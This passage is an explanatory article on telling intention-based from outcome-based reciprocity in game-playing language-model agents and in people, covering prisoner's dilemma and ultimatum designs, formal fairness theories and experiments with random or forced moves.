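# Testing whether language-model agents reciprocate a partner's intentions or only the outcomes

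## Intended moves, realised moves and how an agent can respond to them

Reciprocity means returning good for good and harm for harm. Economists and psychologists study it with simple games played for money or points, and in the last few years researchers have had large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the same games. Most of this work records how often a player cooperates after its partner has cooperated, and how often after its partner has not. These records don't establish whether the player was responding to its partner's intention or to the outcome. The difference can matter. A driver who skids on ice into a parked car may do the same damage as one who rams it on purpose, yet most owners would treat the two drivers differently. In an intention test, the partner either does harm without meaning to or means to do harm and fails, and the experimenter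 observes whether the player responds to the intention or the outcome.

### The games

The usual setting is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose between two moves, cooperate (C) and defect (D), at the same time and without talking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) reports that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the Rand Corporation, ran an early version in 1950 in which two of their colleagues played a hundred rounds. The table gives a standard set of payoffs in points, with the row player's points first.

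| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player plays D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, the player earns 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the partner does, yet two defectors get 1 point each, while two cooperators would get 3 each. Any four payoffs in the same order create the same dilemma. It will also matter later that the partner's cooperation always leaves the player better off than the partner's defection would, by 3 points if the player cooperates and by 4 if the player defects.

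The argument for defecting holds in one-shot play, where the two players meet only once. In repeated play, a player can reward or punish the partner's earlier moves, and cooperation can be the better choice if neither player knows which round is the last. The best-known rule for repeated play is tit-for-tat, which starts with C and then repeats the partner's previous move.

The ultimatum game is also common in this field. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and the responder either accepts the split or refuses it, in which case both get nothing. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reports that responders typically reject low offers, although accepting any offer above zero would leave them richer.

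### How a language model plays

A language model plays such a game through text, and researchers who call it an "agent" in this setting mean little more than that its output counts as a move. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) sent the model the payoff rules written out in sentences, the history of earlier rounds and a question asking for its next choice. The model replied with one letter. A program then calculated both players' points, added the round to the history and sent the model the updated text, for ten rounds in total. The researchers labelled the moves F and J because a word like "cooperate" might itself influence the answer. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) used the letters L and R with the payoffs in the table above, and described only the round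 just played.

A language-model agent cannot see its partner's face or hear an apology. It either reads what the partner meant to do in the prompt or infers it from the sequence of moves.

When language-model agents play each other, a program passes moves between them and can alter a move on the way. This already happens in experiments that do not test intentions. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had models play against copies of themselves, and their software entered a defection when it could not read a model's reply after three attempts. The software behind *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) did so after a single retry. In both cases, the other player sees a defection in the history that neither player chose. Han and colleagues required such entries to stay at or below 2% of decisions, so they can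 hardly have changed the averages, but the copy on the receiving end could not tell that the software had entered the defection.

The *intended move* is the action a player chose, before any error or outside interference. The *realised move* is the action that took effect. The *outcome* is the realised move together with the payoffs it produced.

### Three rules that ordinary play cannot separate

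With these terms it is possible to state three quite different ways of answering a partner.

A *last-move imitator* repeats the partner's last realised move, whatever caused it. Tit-for-tat is a last-move imitator that starts by cooperating. An agent can follow this rule without understanding points or motives, and one line of code can implement it.

*Outcome-based reciprocity* means rewarding or punishing a partner according to the payoffs the partner's move produced. An outcome-based agent cooperates after a move that left it well off and defects after one that left it badly off.

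*Intention-based reciprocity* means rewarding or punishing a partner according to what the partner meant to do, given the options the partner had.

When nothing interferes with the moves, a partner always makes the move it intended. Cooperation gains the other player points, and defection loses them points. All three rules prescribe C in the first situation and D in the second, so collecting more rounds of the same two situations does not help tell the rules apart.

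The difficulty affects the most natural way of measuring reciprocity in language models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and computed how often each cooperated after its opponent had cooperated and after its opponent had defected. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after defection. Affonso classes it as a "strict reciprocator" and describes its play as close to tit-for-tat. That is a fair description of its behaviour, but an imitator, an agent that cared only about its points and an agent that cared only about its partner's intentions would all produce nearly the same two rates.

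Such percentages also don't account for the player's own previous move. In a long run of mutual cooperation, a model that only repeats its own last move also cooperates after its partner has cooperated. Han and colleagues separated the two influences. They measured reciprocity as the difference in cooperation after a partner's C and after a partner's D, averaged over the player's own last move, and persistence as the corresponding difference for the player's own last move, averaged over the partner's. Tit-for-tat scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on persistence. Persistence was larger than reciprocity in all five models they tested, though only modestly so for Claude Haiku 4.5, and reciprocity was negative in Alibaba's Qwen3. Much of what looks like a response to the partner may therefore be the model repeating its own last move.

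Ordinary play can sometimes rule out the explanation that a model simply copies its partner's last move. Pal and colleagues asked each of five models 50 times what it would do after each of the four possible results of the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4 always defected if it had cooperated and the other agent had defected, but always cooperated if both had defected. The partner had defected in both situations, so a model that responds to them in opposite ways is not simply copying. None of the five models was a pure imitator in that experiment. But the results cannot show whether the models were responding to outcomes or to intentions, because every partner described to them had done exactly what it chose to do.

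Observing more rounds of play does surprisingly little to identify the rule behind a player's moves, because several rules often prescribe identical moves even over ten rounds. Han and colleagues therefore report which rule a model's play resembles, not which one it follows. Players have the same difficulty identifying each other's rules. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) showed a reasoning model the last ten rounds of its game against a tit-for-tat program. As mutual defections accumulated in that record, the model increasingly took its opponent for a program that always defects, which is indistinguishable from tit-for-tat after ten rounds of mutual defection.

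### Moves that separate intention from outcome

Experimenters get around this in three ways, each of which has the partner make a move that does not carry its usual meaning.

An *execution error* is a chance event, of known or unknown probability, that replaces the intended move with another. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2013), in *It's the thought that counts*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the computer switched each chosen move to the opposite one with a probability of 1/8. The players knew this probability and, in the main version of the experiment, saw both the move their partner had chosen and the move that took effect. An error can turn intended cooperation into a realised D, called an *accidental defection*, or intended defection into a realised C, called an *accidental cooperation*.

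Experimenters can also hide the intended move and leave players to guess it, which is harder. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) describes how misreadings can compound when an agent mistakes a random flip for a deliberate choice and responds to it, and its partner then adapts to that response.

A *forced move* is one that a random device, a computer or the experimenter makes for the partner, or the only move the partner had. It removes the partner's intention but leaves the payoffs unchanged. The experimenter compares people's responses to a low offer that a proposer chose with their responses to the same offer drawn by lot. A player who cares only about outcomes should reject both equally often. If people reject the lottery offer less often, some rejections of the chosen offer must have been due to the proposer's choice.

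A *restricted choice* is a move the partner picked from a small set of options that the responder can see. An offer of 2 points out of 10 looks greedy if the proposer's only alternative was an even split, but it was the most generous option if the only alternative was to offer nothing. Theories of reciprocity use this comparison to measure *kindness*, which is how much a move gives the other player compared with what the mover could have given.

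These methods differ in how far they separate intention from outcome. Rand and colleagues observe that intentions and outcomes do not conflict in the earlier experiments with random offers and restricted options. Those experiments remove the intention behind an outcome or change its meaning. Only an execution error can give a player a bad result from a well-meaning partner, or a good result from a hostile one.

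### The four cases

That conflict makes possible a *crossed design*, an experiment that includes all four combinations of good or bad intention with good or bad outcome. In the table, the first letter of each case is the partner's intended move and the second is the realised move. The last three columns show the player's next move under each rule, assuming the player knows both of the partner's moves.

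| Case | What the partner did | Last-move imitator | Outcome-based reciprocator | Intention-based reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | Meant to cooperate and did | C | C | C |
| CD | Accidental defection | D | D | C |
| DC | Accidental cooperation | C | C | D |
| DD | Meant to defect and did | D | D | D |

With the intended move written first, ordinary play consists only of CC and DD, where the imitator and the intention-based reciprocator give the same answers. Only CD and DC distinguish them. Across CC, CD, DC and DD, the imitator follows the realised move and answers C, D, C, D, while the intention-based reciprocator follows the intended move and answers C, C, D, D. Rand and colleagues used the same contrast to define two versions of tit-for-tat, one that defects if the partner's action in the last round was D and one that defects if the partner's intention was D.

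The informative cases are rare unless the experimenter deliberately produces them. With an error rate of 1/8 and a partner who intends to cooperate half the time, CD and DC each occur in one round in sixteen on average, so a ten-round game will often contain neither. A partner who always intends to cooperate never produces DC.

The main limit of the test is that it cannot distinguish an imitator from an outcome-based reciprocator, whose columns in the table are identical. A realised C always gives the other player more points than a realised D, so an agent that repeats the partner's letter will always make the same move as one that reciprocates points gained or lost. An agent that answers C, D, C, D has followed the outcome, but it may have been either copying the letters or responding to its gains and losses. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to vary something else, for instance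 the number of points each letter gives.

The opposite result needs the same caution. An agent that answers C, C, D, D is neither copying the realised move nor responding purely to outcomes. But if the prompt states what the partner intended, an agent that merely copies the stated intention gives the same answers without regard for what it means. Self-interest can also produce them. Rand and colleagues point out that when players in their repeated game can see intentions, strategies that ignore realised moves can support the highest equilibrium payoff, so a player who wants only points has a reason to overlook accidents. The four cases separate a response to intention from a response to outcome, but by themselves they don't show why an agent responds as it does.

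Real players need not fit any column exactly. In Charness and Levine's *Intention and Stochastic Outcomes* (2007), people played workers whose pay depended partly on the wage a firm chose and partly on luck. Their rewards and punishments depended strongly on the firm's choice and more modestly on the pay they received. In the experiment by Rand and colleagues, some people were punitive and treated either kind of accident as a defection, while others were tolerant and treated either kind as cooperation. A model may also hardly respond to its partner at all. In Affonso's data, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1% of the time after cooperation and 1.0% after defection. A model that plays this way would answer D in all four cases, so however the accidents were arranged, we couldn't tell from its moves whether it had noticed its partner's intentions.

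## How fairness theories score the same move when the partner's options differ

Economists have several formal theories of why people turn down unfair offers and return favours. Each theory assigns a utility to every move the responder could make, a number that combines her own payoff with whatever else she cares about, and predicts that she will choose the move with the highest utility. The theories differ on whether the options the proposer passed over affect that number.

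A single ultimatum-game offer shows how the theories differ. The proposer has 10 points and offers the responder 2, a split written as 8/2 with the proposer's share first. In the formulas, *x* is the responder's payoff and *y* is the proposer's.

### Theories in which only payoffs count

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published a theory in 1999 in which people dislike unequal payoffs. With two players, the general formula that Capraro and colleagues give for it reduces to

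U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

Here α is the weight the responder puts on being behind, and β is the weight she puts on being ahead. Each "max" sets its penalty to zero when the gap runs the other way. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1, since someone with a β above 1 would be happiest giving all her money away.

Accepting 8/2 leaves the responder 6 points behind, so her utility is 2 − 6α. Refusing gives her 0, so she refuses if α is greater than 1/3. The formula doesn't include the proposer's other options. A responder who refuses 8/2 when the proposer could have offered 5/5 must therefore also refuse it when his only alternative was 10/0, or when he had no alternative.

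Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels proposed a similar theory in 2000. Their responder cares about her own payoff and her share of the total, *x*/(*x* + *y*), which counts as one half if both players get nothing. For a given payoff, she is happiest with an equal share. Accepting 8/2 gives her 2 points and a fifth of the total, while refusing gives her no points and a share of one half. Responders can differ in how they weigh payoff against share, but the partner's other options again don't affect their choice.

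Neither responder strictly reciprocates, because each dislikes the gap in payoffs no matter who caused it. But in an experiment that changes only the proposer's options or intentions, their moves look the same as an outcome-based reciprocator's.

### Kindness as distance from a midpoint

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, made the responder's utility depend on what the proposer could have done. The calculation starts from the most and the least that he could have given her. The least leaves out wasteful options, meaning those that another option would improve on for one player without hurting the other. Halfway between the two lies what Rabin calls the equitable payoff, *e*. The proposer's kindness is

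k = (x − e) / (h − m)

where *x* is what the offer gives her, *h* is the most he could have given her and *m* the least, this time with wasteful options included. Kindness runs from −1 to 1/2, and it is 0 by definition if *h* and *m* are equal. The responder's utility is

U = x + k · (1 + r)

where *r* is the kindness of her own reply, calculated in the same way. If she thinks the proposer unkind, *k* is negative and she gains by making *r* low.

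The prisoner's dilemma illustrates this, with the payoffs 3, 5, 1 and 0 from the earlier table each multiplied by a scale factor *X*. When both players cooperate, each gives the other 3*X* where defection would have given 0, so each has a kindness of 1/2. Cooperating then yields 3*X* + 0.75 and defecting yields 5*X* + 0.25, so cooperation is the better reply as long as *X* is below 1/4. If the partner has no option to defect, the partner's kindness drops to 0 because, as Rabin puts it, "you are not grateful to somebody who is simply doing what he must". The second term in each sum then disappears, and the player defects at any scale.

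Rabin's theory is built for simultaneous moves and goes wrong when one player moves first. It allows an equilibrium in which the second player cooperates even after the first has defected, because it does not require sensible play in situations that the equilibrium never reaches. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, have players revise their beliefs about each other's kindness after every move. They also drop the division, which leaves

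k = x − ½ · (most + least)

U = x + Y · k · r

"Most" and "least" again refer to the most and least the proposer could have given her. *Y*, which is zero or larger, measures how much she cares about reciprocity.

Suppose the proposer expects her to accept whatever he offers. The kindness of 8/2 is then 2 − 3.5 = −1.5 if the alternative was 5/5, 2 − 5 = −3 if it was 2/8, 2 − 1 = +1 if it was 10/0, and 0 if he had no alternative. Refusal hurts both players and counts as wasteful, so the midpoint for her reply is the 8 points he gets if she accepts. This makes *r* −8 for a refusal and 0 for an acceptance. When the alternative was 5/5, refusing yields 12*Y* and accepting yields 2, so she refuses if *Y* is above 1/6. When it was 2/8, she refuses if *Y* is above 1/12. In the other two cases she never refuses, however much she cares about reciprocity.

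These numbers depend on what she thinks the proposer expected. If she thinks he expected her to turn down 8/2, he meant her to have 0 when she could have had 5. His kindness then falls to −2.5, and she refuses if *Y* is above 1/10. When *Y* is between 1/10 and 1/6, acceptance and refusal can therefore each be an equilibrium reply, depending on what both players expect. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger suggest that experimenters may need to measure such beliefs along with the moves.

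Leaving out wasteful options can change whether a move is scored as kind. In one example, the first player in a prisoner's dilemma has a third option that makes both players lose 1,000. If that option counted, the midpoint would drop to about −500, and an ordinary defection that leaves the partner with 0 would look generous.

Rabin's formula divides by the range of payoffs, while Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's does not. Because of this division, 8/2 scores −1/2 whether the alternative is 5/5 or 2/8. The division also keeps Rabin's kindness within fixed bounds, so kindness matters less relative to payoffs as the stakes rise. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's formula multiplies two payoff differences, so making every payoff ten times larger lowers the threshold for refusing from 1/6 to 1/60. Fehr and Schmidt's threshold stays at 1/3.

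### Kindness as a gap times an intention

Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, combine the two approaches. Their formula for kindness is

k = ϑ · (x − y)

The bracket is the gap between the two payoffs, −6 for 8/2. The intention factor ϑ (theta) lies between 0 and 1 and scales the gap according to how deliberate it was. The responder's utility is

U = x + ρ · k · s

where ρ (rho) is how much she cares about reciprocity and *s* is how far her reply moves the proposer's payoff from what he expected.

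For an offer that leaves her behind, the fuller version of the theory sets the factor to 1 if another option would have given her more without putting the proposer behind her. If no option would have given her more, the factor is ε (epsilon), a personal constant between 0 and 1. Someone with an ε of 0 cares only about intended gaps, and someone with an ε of 1 ignores intentions. If the only better options would have put the proposer behind, the factor is 1 − (x′ − y′)/(y − x), but never less than ε. Here x and y are her payoff and the proposer's under the actual offer, and x′ and y′ are their payoffs under the alternative. When there are several alternatives, the theory uses the highest factor that any of them gives.

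In Falk and Fischbacher's theory, 8/2 has a kindness of −6 if the proposer could have offered 5/5. If he could have offered 2/8, ε replaces the factor 1 − 6/6 = 0, so kindness is −6ε. It is also −6ε if he had no alternative or his only alternative was 10/0. The theories conflict on the 2/8 case. By Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's formula, a proposer who keeps 8 is twice as unkind when he turned down 2/8 as when he turned down 5/5. Falk and Fischbacher treat him as less unkind when he turned down 2/8, arguing that nobody can reasonably demand that he take the smaller share.

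They based the factor on a questionnaire in which 111 students in Zurich rated the kindness of different splits from −100 to +100. The average rating of 8/2 was −71.9 when the proposer could choose any split, −47.7 when his only alternative was 2/8 and −31.5 when he had no alternative. The −47.7 rating counts against the midpoint formula. But 8/2 was rated only −9.1 when every other option was worse for the recipient. Respondents evidently gave the proposer some credit for avoiding something worse. The intention factor doesn't reflect this because it equals ε with or without the worse options, whereas the midpoint formula gets that comparison right. However, the students lost no money by giving a low rating, as they would by refusing an offer.

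The theory predicts how likely the responder is to refuse. The more certain the proposer was that she would accept, the larger the payoff gap he planned and the stronger her reason to refuse. With payoffs as fractions of the 10 points, in equilibrium she accepts 8/2 with probability 5/(12ρϑ), or always if that exceeds 1. Falk and Fischbacher use illustrative values of 2 for ρ and 0.2 for ε. With these values, she accepts about 21% of the time if the alternative was 5/5 and always if it was 2/8.

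### Moves as evidence of character

In David Levine's theory of 1998, what matters about a move is what it reveals about the person who made it. For two players, the version in Capraro and colleagues becomes

U = x + y · (a + λb) / (1 + λ)

where *a* is the responder's own altruism, *b* is what she believes the proposer's to be, and λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, is how much his matters to her. Altruism lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value means spite. The fraction is the weight she puts on his payoff. She refuses 8/2 if 2 + 8 times this weight is below 0, which means a weight below −1/4. Take a mildly spiteful responder with an *a* of −0.2 and a λ of 0.5. If she thinks the proposer neutral, her weight is −0.13 and she accepts. If his offer convinces her that his altruism is −0.6, the weight falls to −0.33 and she refuses.

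An offer can reveal how altruistic a proposer is only if more and less altruistic proposers would have chosen differently. Hinz and Nicklisch (2015), in *Reciprocity Models Revisited*, show that 8/2 often fails this condition. A proposer who moves from 8/2 to 5/5 gives up 3 points so that the responder can gain 3. In Levine's theory, everyone, including altruists, values the other player's points less than their own, so every proposer would keep the 8. The responder therefore can't infer his altruism from the offer, and she treats 8/2 the same whether the alternative was 5/5 or 2/8, as Fehr and Schmidt's responder does. This assumes that the proposer doesn't fear refusal. If he does, even a selfish proposer may offer more, which makes the offer harder to interpret.

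The prisoner's dilemma is more revealing because cooperation raises the players' total payoff. With the payoffs in the earlier table, a player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points to give the partner 3, so only a player who puts a weight above 2/3 on the partner's payoff will cooperate for the partner's sake.

### What changes with a lottery or an accident

The table gives each theory's score for the same 8/2 offer. Rabin's kindness score is in the "scaled midpoint" column, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's is in the "midpoint" column, and Falk and Fischbacher's is in the "gap × intention" column. Levine's theory has no kindness score.

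| How the offer of 8/2 came about | Inequality aversion | Scaled midpoint | Midpoint | Gap × intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer chose it over 5/5 | refuse if α > 1/3 | −1/2 | −1.5 | −6 |
| Proposer chose it over 2/8 | refuse if α > 1/3 | −1/2 | −3 | −6ε |
| Proposer chose it over 10/0 | refuse if α > 1/3 | +1/2 | +1 | −6ε |
| Only option, or drawn by lot | refuse if α > 1/3 | 0 | 0 | −6ε |
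| Proposer chose 5/5, a 1-in-8 error made it 8/2 | refuse if α > 1/3 | +1/2 | +1.125 | −6ε |

Only Falk and Fischbacher apply their own formula to a lottery. They predict that people will refuse a random 8/2 split less often than a chosen one, but that some will still refuse it. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger exclude chance moves from their theory, so the 0 in the table comes from their treatment of a player with only one option, whom they count as neither kind nor unkind. In Levine's model, the responder learns nothing about the proposer from a lottery, so she relies on what she already believed.

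None of these theories was designed for execution errors. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger assume that a player who sees a defection takes it as deliberate, never as a failed attempt to cooperate. The last row of the table therefore extends the theories, in what seems the most natural way, to a responder who sees which offer the proposer chose and knows the error rate. Choosing 5/5 gives her 4.625 points on average, because one time in eight she gets 2 instead of 5. Choosing 8/2 gives her 2.375 on average. The midpoint is 3.5, so the choice of 5/5 has a kindness of +1.125 even when she ends up with 2. In Falk and Fischbacher's theory, an accident can at most excuse the gap between their payoffs, and the proposer's good intention earns no credit.

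These two theories differ more sharply after the opposite accident, in which he chose 8/2 and an error turned it into 5/5. His kindness by the midpoint formula is −1.125, and a responder with a *Y* above 8/9 would give up her 5 points to punish him. In Falk and Fischbacher's formula the payoff gap is zero, so the intention factor has no effect and the responder accepts, as an inequality-averse one does. An agent that punishes an unkind choice even when an error has made the payoffs equal therefore fits the midpoint theories and contradicts both Falk and Fischbacher's theory and inequality aversion. A responder who sees only the realised offer has to infer which intention was more likely before applying any of these formulas, and none of them describes how to do that.

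Some pairs of theories make the same predictions in all of these situations. With an ε of 1, Falk and Fischbacher's responder ignores intentions, and no change of options or causes can distinguish her from someone who only dislikes being behind. A single refusal of a chosen 8/2 doesn't distinguish the theories either, because it fits an α above 1/3, a *Y* above 1/6 or a weight below −1/4. In the ultimatum game, a responder can punish but cannot reward, so kindness scores of 0, +1 and +1.125 all lead to acceptance. Her gratitude for a good intention shows up only in a game where she can give something back.

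Levine's theory is hard to distinguish from intention-based reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma. Under his theory, a player who sees that the partner meant to cooperate learns that the partner is probably altruistic, so she treats the partner well whether or not an error changed the partner's move. The predictions differ if she first learns how the partner has treated somebody else and the partner then makes a forced move. She acts on the partner's record in Levine's theory but ignores it in Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's, because a forced move has a kindness of 0.

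### Midpoint or pairwise comparison

The midpoint and the intention factor also reflect different views of how people judge a choice from a longer list. The midpoint depends on both the best and the worst option. If a proposer who could choose between 8/2 and 5/5 can also offer 10/0, the midpoint drops from 3.5 to 2.5 and his 8/2 looks less unkind. The intention factor compares 8/2 with one alternative at a time and keeps the result least favorable to the proposer. As long as 5/5 is available, the factor is 1, however many worse offers he could have made.

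Hinz and Nicklisch tested both views with 496 students at the University of Hamburg, who played twelve ultimatum games online in random order. Every game included the offer 8/2. Seven games had two possible offers and five had four. The 69 proposers chose one offer in each game, and the 427 responders said whether they would accept each possible offer, without learning what anyone had chosen. One point was worth 2 euros, but only one pair in ten was paid, for one randomly drawn game.

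| Game | Alternatives to 8/2 | Midpoint kindness | Intention factor | Responders refusing 8/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (8/2 twice) | 0 | ε | 152 (36%) |
| 2 | 5/5 | −1.5 | 1 | 245 (57%) |
| 3 | 9/1 | +0.5 | ε | 137 (32%) |
| 4 | 7/3 | −0.5 | 1 | 235 (55%) |
| 5 | 4/3 | −0.5 | 1 | 231 (54%) |
| 6 | 3/7 | −2.5 | 1/3 or ε, if larger | 204 (48%) |
| 7 | 3/4 | −1 | 5/6 or ε, if larger | 209 (49%) |
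| 8 | 10/0, 9/1, 5/5 | −0.5 | 1 | 214 (50%) |
| 9 | 9/1, 7/3, 5/5 | −1 | 1 | 260 (61%) |
| 10 | 7/3, 6/4, 5/5 | −1.5 | 1 | 263 (62%) |
| 11 | 10/0, 9/1, 6/4 | 0 | 1 | 205 (48%) |
| 12 | 9/1, 7/3, 6/4 | −0.5 | 1 | 251 (59%) |

The intention factor predicts refusals better than the midpoint formula in the two-option games. Refusals are most common where the factor is 1, in games 2, 4 and 5, and least common where it equals ε, in games 1 and 3. The midpoint formula predicts the most refusals in game 6, where the alternative was 3/7, yet fewer people refused there than in game 4. The intention factor predicts fewer refusals in game 6 than in game 7, but the refusal rates hardly differ. Among the 267 responders who accepted 8/2 in game 1, and so showed no strong objection to the gap itself, 71 refused it in game 6 and 70 in game 7.

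Game 1 is the strongest evidence against a purely intention-based theory. The proposer has only one option, so kindness is 0 whatever anyone expects, and the theory predicts that nobody will refuse. More than a third of responders did. Some of the misses in the other games may come from the assumption, built into the table's midpoint predictions, that proposers expect acceptance, but that assumption doesn't affect the prediction for Game 1. These responders seem to have acted on a dislike of unequal payoffs, which Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger deliberately left out of their theory.

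When the proposer has four options, neither account predicts the refusal rates correctly. The factor is 1 in games 8 to 12, so refusals should be equally common in all five, but the rate is about 60% in games 9, 10 and 12 and about 50% in games 8 and 11. The midpoint formula wrongly predicts equal rates in games 8 and 12. The difference reflects how 8/2 ranks for the responder among the proposer's options. It was the second-best of the four in games 8 and 11, and the worst or second-worst in the other three.

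Hinz and Nicklisch suggest keeping the intention factor but comparing the offer with the median of the proposer's options. This rule reproduces the two groups, though they chose it after seeing the data. It also sets the factor to ε in games 8 and 11, the same as in game 1, where the proposer had no choice. But responders refused about 12 to 15 percentage points more often in games 8 and 11 than in game 1. Some apparently blamed the proposer for passing over 5/5 or 6/4, even when most of his other options were worse.

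## Responses to moves made by a random device or a computer

More than a third of the responders in Hinz and Nicklisch's study rejected an 8/2 split even though the proposer had no other option. When a random device or a computer makes the offer, the proposer has no part in it.

The experimenter uses a game in which one player moves first and a second player, the responder, can then pay to reward or punish the first. The payoffs from each first move are fixed. In one condition the first player picks the move, and in the other a device picks it from the same list, but the first player still receives the payoff. The experimenter tells the responder who or what picks the move.

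In the device condition, the first player has done nothing for the responder to reciprocate, so the response can't be reciprocity in the strict sense. The remaining motives are concerns about the payoffs themselves, such as a dislike of having less than the other player or a wish to share a windfall.

### Offers and wages

Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, asked responders in ultimatum games for the lowest offer they would accept. Some believed that the offer came from a proposer who would keep the rest, some that it came from a third party with no stake, and some that a random device had generated it. Responders set a higher minimum for the self-interested proposer than for the random device. Charness (1998), in *Attribution and Reciprocity in a Simulated Labor Market*, notes that the minimum was also lower for the random device than for the third party in both of Blount's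 studies, though the difference was statistically significant in only one.

Unlike some later experimenters, Blount gave each offer the same probability whether a person or the device made it. But Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, identify two weaknesses in the design. Responders who faced human proposers also had to decide what they would offer as proposers, before they knew which role they would get. Those who faced the random device did not, so the two groups may have approached the decision in different frames of mind. In one condition, the experimenters made the offers but told participants that other people had made them, and some participants may have realized this was false.

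Charness used a simulated labor market, in which the responder could be generous as well as punish. The 122 participants were Berkeley students, half of them employers and half employees. Each employee played ten rounds with changing, anonymous employers. In each round, the employee received a wage between 20 and 120 and then chose an effort level between 0.1 and 1. The employer earned the difference between 120 and the wage, multiplied by the effort level. The employee earned the wage minus 20 for travel and minus the cost of effort, which rose from 0 at the lowest level to 18 at the highest. Employers set the wages in some sessions, draws from a bingo cage set them in others, and the experimenter fixed them in advance in the rest. The table shows the average effort.

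| Wage | Employer set it | Random draw | Experimenter set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–59 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 60–120 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

Effort rose with the wage in all three conditions, so employees shared a high wage even when it did not reflect an employer's goodwill. An employee with a wage of 80 who made the least effort would earn 60 while her employer earned 4, and many employees seem to have found that too unequal.

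Whether the employer chose the wage mattered most when the wage was low. Employees chose more than the minimum effort only 2 times out of 50 when an employer had set a wage below 40, but 17 times out of 66 when a random draw or the experimenter had set it. Fitted effort rose by about 0.095 for every 10 points of wage when employers set the wage and by 0.074 otherwise. Charness attributes 20 to 35% of the rise in effort with wages to reciprocity, but warns that this share probably depends on the payoff formula. The 610 choices also came from only 61 employees, and when Charness counted each employee as a single observation, the difference in slopes was only just significant (p = 0.05). In the published version, *Attribution and Reciprocity in an Experimental Labor Market* (2004), Charness concludes that concern for the distribution of payoffs and reciprocity both play a major role.

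A dislike of inequality cannot explain some employees' generosity. At a wage of 20, an employee who made the least effort earned nothing, while her employer earned 10. Raising her effort to 0.2 would cost her 1 and give the employer another 10, leaving her with a loss and widening the gap between them. Employees accepted a loss of this kind in 5 of the 22 cases in which the bingo cage had produced a wage of 20, and never when an employer had chosen that wage. They may have been willing to give up a little to help someone else a lot.

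### Gifts and losses decided by dice

Falk and colleagues argue that this willingness to help when it costs little can hide the effect of intentions, because people who want to raise the total payoff will do so no matter who or what made the first move. They also note that the employers in Charness's experiment could be more or less generous but could not take anything from their employees. Their own experiment used the moonlighting game, which allows both giving and taking.

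Players A and B each start with 12 points. A either gives B up to 6 points, which the experimenter triples, or takes up to 6 from B. B can then reward A by passing points one for one, which leaves the total payoff unchanged, or give up points to punish A, who loses 3 for each one. A selfish B would do neither.

In the human condition, 33 Bs responded to moves that A chose, while 23 Bs in the random condition responded to moves set by dice. All were students in Zurich, and each point was worth 1 Swiss franc. Every B wrote down a response to each of the 13 possible moves before learning which one applied. The experimenter then went to each B in the random condition and rolled two ten-sided dice in front of her to show her that A had no control over the move.

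The dice produced each move as often as people had chosen it in an earlier experiment, and Bs in the human condition saw the same frequencies. This precaution matters because dice that nearly always took points from B might themselves have angered her. The table shows the average number of points A gained or lost from B's response.

| Move | A chose it | Dice chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Take 6 from B | −8.09 | −1.43 |
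| Take 3 from B | −4.70 | −2.26 |
| Neither give nor take | −0.88 | −0.78 |
| Give 3 to B | +2.64 | −0.30 |
| Give 6 to B | +6.55 | +1.39 |

For every extra point that A chose to give, B's response raised A's payoff by about 1.2 points. When dice chose A's move, the increase was 0.3 points, significant only at the 10% level. The median B in the random condition neither rewarded nor punished any of the 13 moves.

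In the random condition, 7 of the 23 Bs acted selfishly, never rewarding or punishing, while 9 recognizably reciprocated and 7 showed no clear pattern. In the human condition, 25 of the 33 Bs recognizably reciprocated, 8 showed no clear pattern, and none acted selfishly throughout. Theories based only on payoffs do not predict the greater selfishness in the random condition, and theories based only on intentions do not predict that anyone would reciprocate there. Falk and colleagues conclude that a theory needs to include both payoffs and intentions, as Falk and Fischbacher's does. They add that theories based on the partner's character cannot explain the 4 Bs in the random condition who both rewarded and punished, since B cannot learn anything about A from a roll of the dice.

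The individual choices suggest that people who resent a loss punish A less when dice caused it, while people who share a windfall share almost as much either way. Among Bs who punished, the average B spent nearly 5 points after A chose to take 6, but less than 2 after the dice did. Among Bs who rewarded, the average reward for a gift of 6 was 9.9 points if A chose it and 8.5 if the dice did. The share of Bs who rewarded fell more, from 61% to 35%. Only 8 Bs rewarded and 5 punished in the random condition, so this pattern needs to be tested in a larger sample.

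Asking for responses in advance may also have exaggerated the effect of intentions. A referee suggested to Falk and colleagues that people may get angry just imagining someone taking their money, but get angry at bad luck only after it happens. In that case, Bs would have punished more when dice decided the move if they had responded after seeing the roll.

### Returning money that nobody sent

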